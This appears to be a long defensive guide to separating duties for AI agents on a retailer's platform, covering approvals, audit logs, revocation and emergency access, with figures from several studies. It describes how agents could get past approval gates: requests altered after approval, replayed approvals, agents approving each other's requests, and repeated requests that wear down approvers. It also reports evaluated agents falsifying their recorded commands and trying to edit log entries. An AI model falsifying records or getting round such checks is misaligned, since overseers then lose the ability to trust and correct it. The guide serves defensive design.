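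*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, under which the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Daniel's approval should likewise be valid only for a limit of 500 pounds. Approving a temporary elevation for Ruth wouldn't meet this condition, because she could then change any setting her role covers.

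### The request and the exact difference

Ruth writes down her reason for the change. The platform then works out the difference from the settings themselves and shows it to Daniel:

| | Now | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit per order | 100 pounds | 500 pounds |
| Agents affected | 40 | 40 |
| Most that agents could refund in a day | 200,000 pounds | 1,000,000 pounds |

The last row assumes that all 2,000 daily orders are large enough. After seeing it, Daniel might ask why all 40 agents need the new limit. If Ruth raised the limit only for five agents that handle kitchen appliances, the maximum would be 300,000 pounds.

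People who approve agents' actions usually see much less than this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw one-line command, and previews of the change appear mainly for file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them.

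Even an exact difference may leave out information Daniel needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For example, if an operator paused the retailer's fraud-checking agent yesterday, a 500-pound limit is riskier than it was last week. The request should therefore list recent and pending changes to related settings. It should also give the limit's history, since five increases of 80 pounds have the same result as one of 400.

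An agent can do much of the drafting, such as counting last month's manual refunds, suggesting a figure and explaining the reasons. But code that the agent can't alter must produce the table, and the page should label the explanation as the agent's. Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of using trusted code, with 15 language models as the approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description of an action, and 98 per cent when trusted code generated the description from the action itself. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Daniel would notice a problem, but he can't spot a mismatch between a description and a change unless he sees the change.

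The agent must not approve or apply the change. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* describes a similar process in Entra ID for people who need temporary membership of a privileged group. Approvers can't approve their own requests, and service principals, the identities that programs use, can't approve any. Once the change is approved, a small program that does nothing else should apply it.

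### Proving who approved

Daniel is already signed in when he reads the request, but he must prove his identity again before approving it. Otherwise anyone who found his laptop unlocked could approve in his name. AWS (2026) added this step to its multi-party approval service, which holds certain operations until enough people have agreed. When an approver votes, the service emails a six-digit code, which the approver must enter within 10 minutes.

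AWS added the code to stop the administrators of its sign-in service from resetting an approver's login and voting as that person. The retailer has the same weakness. Daniel manages the identity records, so he could reset Ruth's login, request a change as Ruth and approve it as himself. An emailed code would stop him only if he had no control over the email system. The retailer can also require a second root administrator to agree before anyone replaces a colleague's hardware key.

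A fresh sign-in shows that Daniel was present but not what he agreed to. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that the existing method of requiring fresh authentication leaves no lasting record of the approval. It proposes that the approver sign the exact action. Daniel's hardware key can do this, but Kodathala and colleagues warn that such keys don't display what they sign, so he still depends on the page to show him the right change. In their experiments, approving on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a confirmation displayed by trusted code on the agent's own computer, though a phone would still help if an attacker took over that computer.

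### One approval for one change

The platform stores Daniel's signature with a hash of the change, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses. Just before applying the change, a program recalculates the hash. If somebody has edited the request from 500 pounds to 5,000, the hashes differ and the program does not apply the change. Kodathala and colleagues found that the action could still change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this.

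A sensible scope for the hash is everything in the table that Daniel saw, including the old values. If it covered only the new limit, someone could double the number of agents to 80 after Daniel approved, raising the most the agents could refund in a day to 2 million pounds. If it covered the entire configuration, correcting a spelling in one agent's display name would cancel the approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin give a similar rule, under which the software rechecks an approval's conditions at the last moment and the approval lapses if they have changed.

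The approval must also work only once. Suppose the retailer raises the limit from 100 to 500 pounds, discovers a fraud and lowers it back to 100. The old approval covers a change from 100 to 500, so it would match the settings again, and anyone who could resubmit it could undo the correction. To prevent this, the program marks the approval as used in the same step that changes the limit.

The program then reads the limit back from the enforcement point and tries two refunds on invented orders. One for 450 pounds should succeed, and one for 501 should fail. If operators have their own working limit still set at 100 pounds, the first refund will fail too, and they will have to raise that limit before customers see any difference. Ruth and Daniel receive the result.

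If Daniel doesn't answer, the request expires. If silence counted as consent, a thief could submit a request on Friday evening and have it approved because nobody responded. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* sets the period at 24 hours and counts silence as rejection. Microsoft also allows 24 hours to approve requests for group membership. Snowflake, a data storage company, allows three days by default, according to the engineering blog Classmethod, while a sample policy for a Microsoft agent toolkit gives approvers 30 minutes. For the retailer, 24 hours is reasonable, since operators can keep refunding espresso machines by hand.

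AWS's service covers only a fixed list of AWS operations, so the retailer would have to build its own version for the refund limit. In particular, it should copy AWS's rule that nobody can change an active approval team's members or the number of votes it requires without the team's approval. Snowflake also requires approval policies to include protection against changes to the policies themselves. Without such a rule, Ruth could replace Daniel with a more agreeable colleague before submitting her request.

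### Jing's test of a complete approval system

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much several of these parts contribute. Jing's system divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the decision again before carrying out the action, and an auditor reviews the records later. The agent can't modify the gate, its policy or the records.

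The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the gate, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system, starting with one that executed everything.

Under direct execution, 98.3 per cent of the attempts to get past the gate succeeded, excluding five that could never have run. A simple gate that checked each command's text reduced this to 43.6 per cent, and the full governance layer reduced it to 30.8 per cent. Adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7 per cent. Much of the reduction came from the sandbox, which restricts what a command can do even after the gate lets it through.

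The two results most relevant to Ruth's change concern approvals. In an early version, an approval covered the description of a task but not the file that would run, so the file could be changed after approval. When the executor also checked the file's bytes just before running it, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of altered requests and other misused approvals, up from 61.3 per cent. In live tests, two of seven altered requests deleted a decoy file before this fix, and none ran after it. When each approval was also limited to a single use, the system blocked 100 per cent of replayed approvals, up from 77.8 per cent.

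Jing found these two faults and two others by running the benchmark, after design review had missed all four. One of the others was a programming error that made two kinds of request fail every time. It looked like caution because the system recorded the failures as refusals.

However, the finished system refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate itself refused none of them. Jing traces the refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and those the sandbox allowed, which an organisation could largely avoid by giving both the same list of folders.

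Jing also tested whether instructions alone would be enough. Three models were told to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. They permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. However, Jing's headline figures count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The 78.1 per cent appears to follow the same rule, so it probably includes some cases in which a model asked for approval as instructed. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

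The results come from a single-author preprint that uses the author's own benchmark on one Windows computer. Most of the cases involve privileged actions in general, such as deleting files, so the percentages don't carry over to changes in an agent's configuration. The 7.7 per cent also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five succeeded (7.6 per cent), but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted. The case for exact-content checks and single-use approvals is stronger than these figures, because it follows from how approvals work. The benchmark measures how well code enforces an approver's decision, but not whether the decision is a good one.

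### How much a second approver adds

Suppose an agent drafts the change, and Ruth and Daniel each miss a bad change one time in ten. If they review it independently, the chance that both miss it is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Now suppose that Daniel simply follows Ruth half the time and reviews the change properly the other half:

0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent

The second approver still helps, but more than five times as many bad changes get through. Daniel may follow Ruth because he trusts her, or because she knows the refund policy better. The platform can hide her recommendation until he has recorded his own view, but in a team of three he will usually know who sent the request and what she thinks of it.

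The calculation also assumes that Ruth is reviewing somebody else's draft. If she wrote the change herself, or is acting dishonestly, Daniel is the only reviewer and the chance of a miss is back to 10 per cent.

In some systems with two or more approvers, a request can pass with approval from only one person besides the requester. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers for each privileged group, but the first to respond decides the request, so the others only provide cover for absences. Snowflake requires two approvals by default, but it lets approvers approve their own requests and counts those approvals, so an approver's request needs only one other person's agreement.

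A rule that any two of three people can approve has a less obvious weakness. If all three vote and one rejection doesn't end the request, a bad change passes whenever at least two of them miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent

Adding a third approver nearly triples the risk, because more pairs of approvers could both miss the problem and approve a bad change. If a single rejection ends the request, a bad change passes only when the first two people to answer both miss the problem, so the risk returns to 1 per cent. However, one overcautious approver can then block every change.

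### Approval fatigue

A miss rate of one in ten is optimistic for people who answer many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as a state in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent, and each saw one permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

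If Ruth and Daniel were that inattentive, each would miss 86.4 per cent of bad changes. Even if they worked independently, both would miss about 75 per cent, so adding a second tired reviewer helps little when the first is also tired.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than Daniel would because they weren't working on their own projects. But Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people approve out of habit. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A platform shouldn't treat an action as safe just because someone has approved it 20 times.

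The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing agents only where human judgment changes the outcome. If the retailer sends root administrators only the 15 highest-tier requests each week, they have three to review per working day, few enough to read properly.

However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better approval decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually. Another wrote rules in advance that said "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that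 wrote them had a 20-percentage-point lower rate of blocking excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

Some changes should therefore never reach an approver. If the retailer has decided that no agent may edit the log, the platform should refuse such a request instead of asking Daniel each time. The same AWS guidance also warns against standing approvals that cover every future operation of one type. The retailer should allow no standing approvals for the highest tier.

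*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other remedies, including adding deliberate friction, moving people between tasks, choosing reviewers with the right expertise and flagging low-quality approvals. For example, Daniel might have to type the new limit himself, and the platform might flag any approval he gives within ten seconds. But typing "500" can also become a habit, and rotation is limited with only three administrators.

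The retailer could also plant harmless test requests that contain an obvious error. With one test a month, it would learn fairly slowly how often an approver misses errors, because someone who caught all 12 in a year could still have a true miss rate as high as 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. AWS also offers test approvals, but these confirm that approvers are active and reachable, not that they read requests carefully, according to its *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

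A compromised agent may also try to wear people down with repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues' design limits the rate of requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals, but repeated requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time against a simulated human approver. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, but it is a reason for the retailer to keep agents from submitting highest-tier requests at all. If agents can only draft, they can fill Ruth's list of drafts but can't send anything to Daniel.

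Anthropic's automated check, which uses a model, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its study. The testers caught six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. This small gain doesn't justify removing human reviewers from the retailer's process, because the commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, whereas the right refund limit depends on the retailer's products, its fraud losses and how much it is willing to risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. AWS adds that a model which reads the same untrusted text as the request may be misled when judging the risk. The retailer can gain most of the benefit by letting an automated check refuse changes but not approve them.

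### When agents approve each other's requests

An organisation with many requests may want one agent to review another's. Jing quotes an industry analysis which warns that agents can in effect approve their own requests by "routing through each other". If agent 17 proposes a higher refund limit and agent 23 approves it, the log shows two identities, as it would for Ruth and Daniel. But the two agents may run the same model and read the same misleading email. Suppose each misses a bad change one time in ten, and agent 23 repeats agent 17's mistake nine times in ten and otherwise reviews independently:

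0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.091, or 9.1 per cent

Using two agents is hardly better than using one. Using a different model for the second would probably make their mistakes less similar, but the same planted instruction could still mislead both. Jing's experiment did not cover agents working together.

The remedy is to count only approvals from people, as Microsoft does when it bars service principals from approving. This fails if an agent uses a person's login. Entra's agent users, which exist for services that accept only users, might also get past this rule, so the retailer should test whether they can approve. Requiring approvers to touch a hardware key prevents most of these bypasses, though an agent may still persuade a person to touch it.

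An agent can also pass an approval to another agent after a person has granted it. Suppose the retailer's policy lets an operator approve a single refund of 140 pounds, and she approves one for agent 17. If the approval doesn't name the agent and the order, agent 17 could hand it to agent 23, which could use it for a different customer. The hash should therefore cover both the agent and the order. This prevents agent 23 from using the approval directly, but agent 17 could still make the refund on agent 23's behalf, so the operator needs to see where the request began.

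### Teams without a second person

A shop with one owner and two agents has nobody in Daniel's position. Someone working alone can't use AWS's approval service, which requires at least three approvers per team and at least two approvals per request.

The owner could ask an accountant or a business partner to approve changes. AWS's teams can be shared across accounts, so the approvers needn't all work in the same part of an organisation. But an outsider may be hard to reach and may approve whatever the owner asks for without understanding it. An accountant can judge whether a 500-pound limit is affordable but may not notice that the change applies to both agents when only one needs it.

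A compulsory delay doesn't require a second person. The platform could hold each change for 24 hours, notify the owner by email and phone, and apply it only after a fresh sign-in the next day. This gives the owner time to discover a stolen login or reconsider a hasty decision. It doesn't protect against a thief who also controls the owner's email account and phone. It also isn't an independent review, since an owner who misunderstood a setting will probably still misunderstand it the next day.

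The owner can also limit the damage from a wrong decision by making the change small and temporary. If each agent handles 50 orders a day, a limit of 500 pounds could cost the shop up to 50,000 pounds a day, compared with 15,000 pounds for a limit of 150. The new limit could return to 100 pounds after a week unless the owner renews it. The platform has to enforce that date. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

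The retailer needs similar arrangements for holidays. If Daniel is away, the finance director could approve Ruth's change with a login that can approve requests but can't edit settings. She may judge the cost of refunds better than Daniel, but she would need training to recognise a dangerous change to an identity record. Her login would also need the same protection as his.

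## Testing the separation, recording changes and withdrawing access

Ruth and Daniel's review of the refund limit achieves little if an operator can set the limit by editing a file. The retailer can find out whether this is possible only by trying it, and the same is true of every other combination of person, operation and route.

### The test matrix

An agent, an operator and a root administrator could each attempt the twelve operations in the retailer's table. Each could use the console (the administrative screens), the application programming interface (API), or files and deployment, which includes editing a settings file on the server. That makes 3 × 12 × 3 = 108 checks. The retailer writes down the expected result of each check before running any of them, so that nobody can explain away a surprise afterwards.

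| Operations | Agent | Operator | Root administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent, resume an agent, change the model | Refuse on all routes | Allow by console and API, refuse by file | Allow by console and API, refuse by file |
| Edit a policy, raise the refund limit, create an identity, change an owner or role, issue a credential, add a tool, change the log's retention | Refuse on all routes | Refuse on all routes | Allow by console and API with a second approval, refuse by file |
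| Deploy a new version, restore a backup | Refuse on all routes | Refuse on all routes | Allow through the deployment pipeline with a second approval, refuse by console and API |

In total, 28 requests should succeed and 80 should fail. Even root administrators can't edit a settings file directly, because that would bypass approval and leave the change unrecorded.

Some checks need to cover both a case where the action should succeed and one where it should fail. Ruth edits policies, so her login should not be able to shorten the log's retention period, but the log administrator's should. An operator should be able to resume an agent that a colleague paused but not one that Daniel paused.

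A refused request is evidence that the separation works only if the request would otherwise have succeeded. Before Hossain and Mahmud called any model, they wrote each protected value to a spare copy of Dispach's settings with the check removed, then read it back. If a field had been impossible to save, a model's failure to change it would have looked like restraint. The retailer can repeat each refused request with the login of a root administrator authorised to make it. If the repeated request also fails, a misspelt field name may have caused the original refusal. The tester should also read the setting afterwards, and count attempts as well as saved changes.

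When a system refuses one operation, that is poor evidence that it will refuse a related one. Jing assumed that a sandbox that blocked writes outside its permitted folder would also block deletions there. The sandbox blocked those writes on every drive, but it let an agent delete a decoy file on a different drive without an error. Likewise, a platform that stops operators from creating identities may still let them change existing ones.

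Dangerous tests should run on a copy of the platform that has no connection to the live one. Jing used a copy because running the attacks live could have destroyed the gate under test. In an early run without the sandbox, two attacks still reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. A copy's settings may differ from the live platform's, so the retailer should repeat the harmless checks on the live platform with a test agent that can't make payments.

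### Why some requests must succeed

The matrix includes the 28 legitimate changes because a platform that refused everything would still pass the other 80 of the 108 checks. Jing's system, which had a programming error that looked like caution, would have passed those 80 in the same way.

These tests also reveal lockouts. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the documentation for a platform that governs agents, includes a rule that admits people only from approved network addresses. The rule also covers changes to policies, so an administrator working from any other address can't edit or delete it. If the retailer made this mistake, it would find out when each administrator tried to change a policy from their usual place of work, while somebody could still correct the rule.

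The same rule also blocks agents acting for people if it lists only office addresses, because their requests come from the platform's own network. Redpanda recommends sending a request from every kind of caller and comparing the address in the audit log with the rule.

Monitoring tools should be tested with a fault that ought to trigger an alarm. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a platform built by their company, Aurite AI, in which a component meant to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The component treated the absence of errors as a sign of health, so it looked the same disconnected as it did working. The retailer can alter one record in a test log each month and see whether an alert arrives.

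### What a zero proves

Suppose a safeguard depends on a model's behaviour, which varies from one attempt to the next. If it fails with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

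After 300 attempts without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1 per cent. If the retailer relied on that safeguard for 2,000 orders a day, it could average up to about 20 failures a day.

The bound on the failure rate is looser when attempts resemble each other. Hossain and Mahmud's instructions that named the protected fields never failed in 36 direct requests, which suggests a bound of about 8 per cent. The exact formula gives 39 per cent when applied to their effective sample of about six. Neither figure covers the indirect requests, which the same instructions failed to stop.

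A fixed rule needs different evidence. If the enforcement point compares the caller's tier with the required tier, sending it the same request 300 times is little better than sending it once. Different results come from a different route, a different form of the request, or a server running an old version of the code. The retailer should therefore read the code, test every route and try values on both sides of each limit, such as refunds of 100 pounds and 100.01 pounds. The formula gives no useful bound for the 167 cases in which Dispach's check saved no protected change. It would give 1.8 per cent, but the check always works within the configuration tool and never against a shell.

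The results go out of date when the platform changes. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against reviewing agents' access only once a year, as organisations often do for people, because new tools and prompts change agents' permissions much faster. The retailer can run the scripted checks after every deployment, new tool or role change and have someone sign and date the results each quarter.

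### What a change record contains

For Ruth's change to the refund limit, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Ruth, with her administrative login and hardware key |
| Approved by | Daniel, with his signature on the hash of the change |
| Change | Refund limit for five kitchen-appliance agents, from 100 pounds to 500 pounds |
| Reason | Espresso machines cost up to 450 pounds |
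| Route and version | Console; policy version 32 replaces version 31 |
| Times | Requested, approved, applied, and confirmed by each enforcement point |
| Result | Test refund of 450 pounds succeeded; test refund of 501 pounds failed |

The version number matters because the meaning of a setting can change. If "refund" later includes gift cards, an investigator needs to know which definition applied when Daniel approved the limit. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of a definition and link each record to the version that was in force. When the change is a new credential, the record should identify the key without containing it, so that people who read the log can't use the key.

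The log also needs to record refused requests, but a refused agent may retry in a loop and fill the log. For actions that their platform doesn't recognise, Oswal and Cadeddu keep one row per type of action, however many times an agent tries it. They store the parameters' names but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. The retailer could add a count to each row to record the number of attempts.

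Agents must not write their own records. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites an independent investigation in which agents under evaluation shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators found no successful attempt. At the retailer, the enforcement point writes the record, and agents have no access to where it is stored.

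Ruth can't edit the log either. If she raised the limit to 5,000 pounds for a friend's order and lowered it again ten minutes later, the settings would look normal and only the log would show the changes.

The log administrator is harder to guard against. One common method is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks every later link. Oswal and Cadeddu also sign the records, but acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole chain. Only someone with an earlier copy could then prove the change. The retailer can send a copy to the finance director every night. She should also check that each copy continues from the previous one, because a chain with its final records missing can still look valid.

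### Records that disappear by accident

Jing's system recorded every decision when requests arrived one at a time. When several programs wrote to the log simultaneously, records vanished without any error:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 half-written lines. Software that read the log skipped damaged lines silently, so an investigator wouldn't have known anything was missing. Jing fixed the losses by adding a file lock, which lets only one program write at a time, and by writing each record in a single operation and forcing it to disk. No records disappeared in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

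The percentages come from a stress test of one program on one computer, so the retailer can't use them to predict how many records it would lose. But they show that a log can pass an ordinary test and still fail when 40 agents use it at once. The lock would add little delay. If a write normally took 2 milliseconds, the lock would add 7, or about 14 seconds a day over 2,000 orders. The lock works only if every program that writes to the log uses it, so the retailer should also number the records and check for gaps.

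Long logs can also be slow to search. With 50,000 lines in the log, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval. After Jing changed the search to start from the end, it took less than one millisecond. The retailer's log would reach that length in 25 days at one line per order. Administrators who find the log slow should improve the search before considering deleting old records.

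### Stopping an agent and revoking its tokens

Suppose a faulty update makes agent 17 refund old orders as well as new ones, at 100 pounds every five seconds. The retailer is losing 1,200 pounds a minute. Withdrawing the agent's access takes four steps, and their order matters:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Revoke its tokens and any credential that can renew them.
3. End its open sessions and queued work.
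4. Confirm the result at every enforcement point.

An operator can take the first step, pausing the agent, alone because it requires less authority than widening the agent's powers. In Oswal and Cadeddu's platform, each time an agent asks to act, the enforcement point checks whether it has been stopped, so a stop applies to the agent's next action. If the retailer had to wait for a ten-minute token to expire, it could lose another 12,000 pounds. The check has to be fast because it runs on every request, and Oswal and Cadeddu warn that operators hesitate to use a slow stop control.

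A platform can also stop an agent automatically. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes rules that examine an agent's behaviour over a period and block the agent at the gateway if they apply. The retailer could stop any agent that issues more than 20 refunds in ten minutes. An agent mustn't be able to undo the stop, and Redpanda has a built-in policy that forbids this and overrides any permission that would allow it.

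Daniel then revokes agent 17's tokens. He waits until the agent has been stopped because it could otherwise request new tokens while he revoked the old ones. He also has to consider the long-lived credential used to request those tokens. If five agents share a blueprint, revoking its credential disables all five, so he should disable agent 17's identity instead unless the credential itself may have leaked.

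### Open sessions and queued work

Agent 17 may have sent refunds to the payment company's overnight queue before the operator paused it. The queue has already accepted them, so it no longer needs the agent or its token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how common signs of a successful stop can mislead:

| Sign | What it shows | What may continue |
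|---|---|---|
| The platform accepts a cancellation | It has received or attempted the request | Queued work and tasks passed to other agents |
| The agent's program exits | That program has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other credentials |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, stored permissions and work already accepted |

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured the gap between stop controls and actual enforcement in agent frameworks, and published a gate to close it. Zhu and Wang place the block in the service that completes the action. In their tests, work that an agent had already scheduled still went through when they only cancelled it, or when they withdrew the authority behind it without blocking the final service. It failed once they had both withdrawn the authority and blocked the service. This was a small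 test of their own software, with 17 cases, but the reason for the result applies more widely: a service that never checks whether authority is still valid can act on authority that someone has withdrawn.

The retailer therefore asks the payment company to hold every queued refund from agent 17. The payment company shouldn't empty the whole queue, because it also contains legitimate refunds from the other 39 agents. Each queued refund has to include the identity of the agent that sent it, and the payment company has to check that identity just before it pays.

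People's access raises the same problem. When an administrator assigns someone a new role in OpenClaw, the program immediately closes that person's connections. If an administrator changes the scopes granted to a person's login, OpenClaw also cancels work retained or delegated under the old grant, and restoring the grant doesn't revive the old authority. Suppose an operator loses her access at noon because of a suspicious sign-in and gets it back at two o'clock. A command that a thief queued under her name that morning shouldn't run when her access returns. She has to resubmit any legitimate work, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the risk.

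OpenClaw applies edits to its role settings without a restart only when live reloading is switched on. Runs it has already admitted finish or are cancelled in the usual way, so an administrator still needs to check for work in progress.

### Confirming the result everywhere

Redpanda warns that a saved policy is "not yet an enforcement guarantee", because changes take time to reach the enforcement points. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests what happens when a change never reaches some of those points.

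One experiment used a system with eight gateways that checked agents' calls. Each of two receivers passed revocations to four of the gateways. When the connection between one receiver and its gateways was deliberately blocked, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways never received the revocation and let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test (49.78 per cent). When the connection worked, the gateways let through none.

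The result was the same in 30 rounds on each of two installations. The percentage reflects how Liu and colleagues divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. They also tested the fault with a working agent that chose its own next steps. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. With the fault, 344 calls got through, and 145 of them changed files or databases.

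Checking the receiver's records could not have revealed the problem, because they look the same whether or not the gateways have applied the change. Liu and colleagues therefore require confirmation from every gateway and separate evidence that no forbidden action took effect. If the retailer runs four copies of its enforcement point, all four must confirm that they have blocked agent 17. The payment company's records must also show no new refunds from that agent.

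One copy may not respond. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts (finished, not finished and indeterminate) and never treat a timeout as success. The retailer can limit the danger by making each copy reject agents' requests after 60 seconds without contact from the control plane. Agent 17 could then issue at most about 12 more refunds, or 1,200 pounds, through a disconnected copy. But a fault in the control plane would stop all 40 agents after a minute.

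*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent platforms, includes the revocation delay, actions completed before the revocation and any remaining exposure in the audit record. If revocation exceeds a declared time limit, people take over. For the retailer, a one-minute limit would fit the 60-second rule, and the platform should call a root administrator once that limit passes.

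### Using the same controls on the platform's own agents

A platform often runs its own automated programs, which may have more power than the agents it supervises. Oswal and Cadeddu's platform has internal agents that read audit records, send evidence to customers' security systems and keep identity records consistent. Like customers' agents, each one proves its identity, asks for permission before acting, and stops if someone has activated its stop control. The platform records each decision in the same signed log.

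Internal actions and customers' actions have separate names, so a customer's policy can't permit an internal action by accident. Because an agent could still send a request with an internal name, the platform also checks that the connection belongs to an internal agent.

This closes a common gap, since an administrator who stops an agent at the retailer would otherwise have to remember a different procedure for maintenance programs. However, the ordinary stop control could then also stop the program that sends the nightly log to the finance director. As with the fraud-checking agent, an operator shouldn't be able to pause that program, and a missing copy of the log should raise an alert.

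Identity, permission and records are three of Oswal and Cadeddu's five "primitives". The other two are discovering which agents exist and knowing what each agent is made of. The platform's request path doesn't yet check what an agent is made of, so an agent with a compromised software package could pass every check as long as it asked only for permitted actions. Oswal and Cadeddu sell the platform and have tried it in a few private pilots. They present their paper as a description of a design, not an evaluation, and concede that applying a flawed control to oneself doesn't correct the flaw.

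### Emergency access

If the retailer's central sign-in service fails, none of the three root administrators can reach the control plane. Emergency access is a sealed, closely monitored credential kept for such failures. Microsoft recommends that each organisation using Entra have at least two emergency accounts and use them only when normal administrative accounts can't be used.

Emergency access accounts must not depend on the systems whose failure they are meant to survive. Practical 365, a trade publication, says they should work without an external identity provider. Tenable's *1.1.2 (L1) Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined* reproduces a security benchmark that exempts at least one of them from conditional access policies, which can block a sign-in because of its location or device. This exemption prevents a badly written policy from locking everyone out at once.

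The exemption leaves a very powerful login with fewer automatic checks, so physical protection has to compensate. The benchmark calls for a random password of at least 16 characters and hardware keys stored in a secure, fireproof place. The retailer could put one account's key in the finance director's safe and the other's in a safe in a different building. An emergency account can also bypass the rule that two people approve each change, so opening either safe should require two people. Every sign-in should alert all three root administrators and the finance director.

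Stopping a runaway agent shouldn't require any of this, since operators can pause agents with their ordinary logins.

### Losing the root credential

A lost root credential and a stolen one require different responses. If the retailer has lost the password to its cloud account, two people should complete the provider's recovery process together, one with access to the account's email and the other to its phone number. They should then replace the password, register new second-factor devices and store the devices separately. Recovery is simpler in OpenClaw, which has a command for creating the first administrator.

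A thief with the root credential may have created other ways in, so changing the password isn't enough. The retailer should:

1. change the password and second factor from a computer that the thief hasn't touched, then end every open session
2. pause all agents
3. compare every identity, credential, role and policy with the finance director's copy of the log, and remove anything without an approved change behind it
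4. restore the configuration from a backup made before the theft if the differences are too numerous to check
5. run the test matrix again before resuming the agents

The copy of the log is essential because the thief could have edited the original. If the retailer restores a backup, Daniel also has to cancel any old logins that come back with it.

### Drills

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends testing emergency accounts every quarter and replacing their credentials every 90 days, or immediately after a relevant change of staff. Without tests, an organisation may discover during a crisis that a credential has expired, someone has disabled the account or the alerts don't work. A fault that can begin at any time stays hidden for six months on average with yearly tests and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

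The retailer can test withdrawal on the same day. An operator pauses a test agent that has a fake refund in the queue, and a colleague measures how long each enforcement point takes to confirm the stop. Once a year, the drill should also include disconnecting one enforcement point and restoring a backup to a separate copy of the platform. People who rarely handle incidents should take turns leading the drill, because the most experienced administrator may be on holiday during a real incident.

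### Acceptance checklist

The retailer can accept the separation when the finance director has seen evidence for each of these points:

- All 108 checks gave the expected answer on the current version, including the 28 that should succeed.
- Each refused request succeeded when someone with the right authority made it by a permitted route.
- No agent can write to the log, and nobody who changes policies can edit or delete its records.
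- Forty simultaneous writers left no gaps in the log, and a deliberately altered record set off an alert.
- Someone outside the platform's administration has last night's copy of the log.
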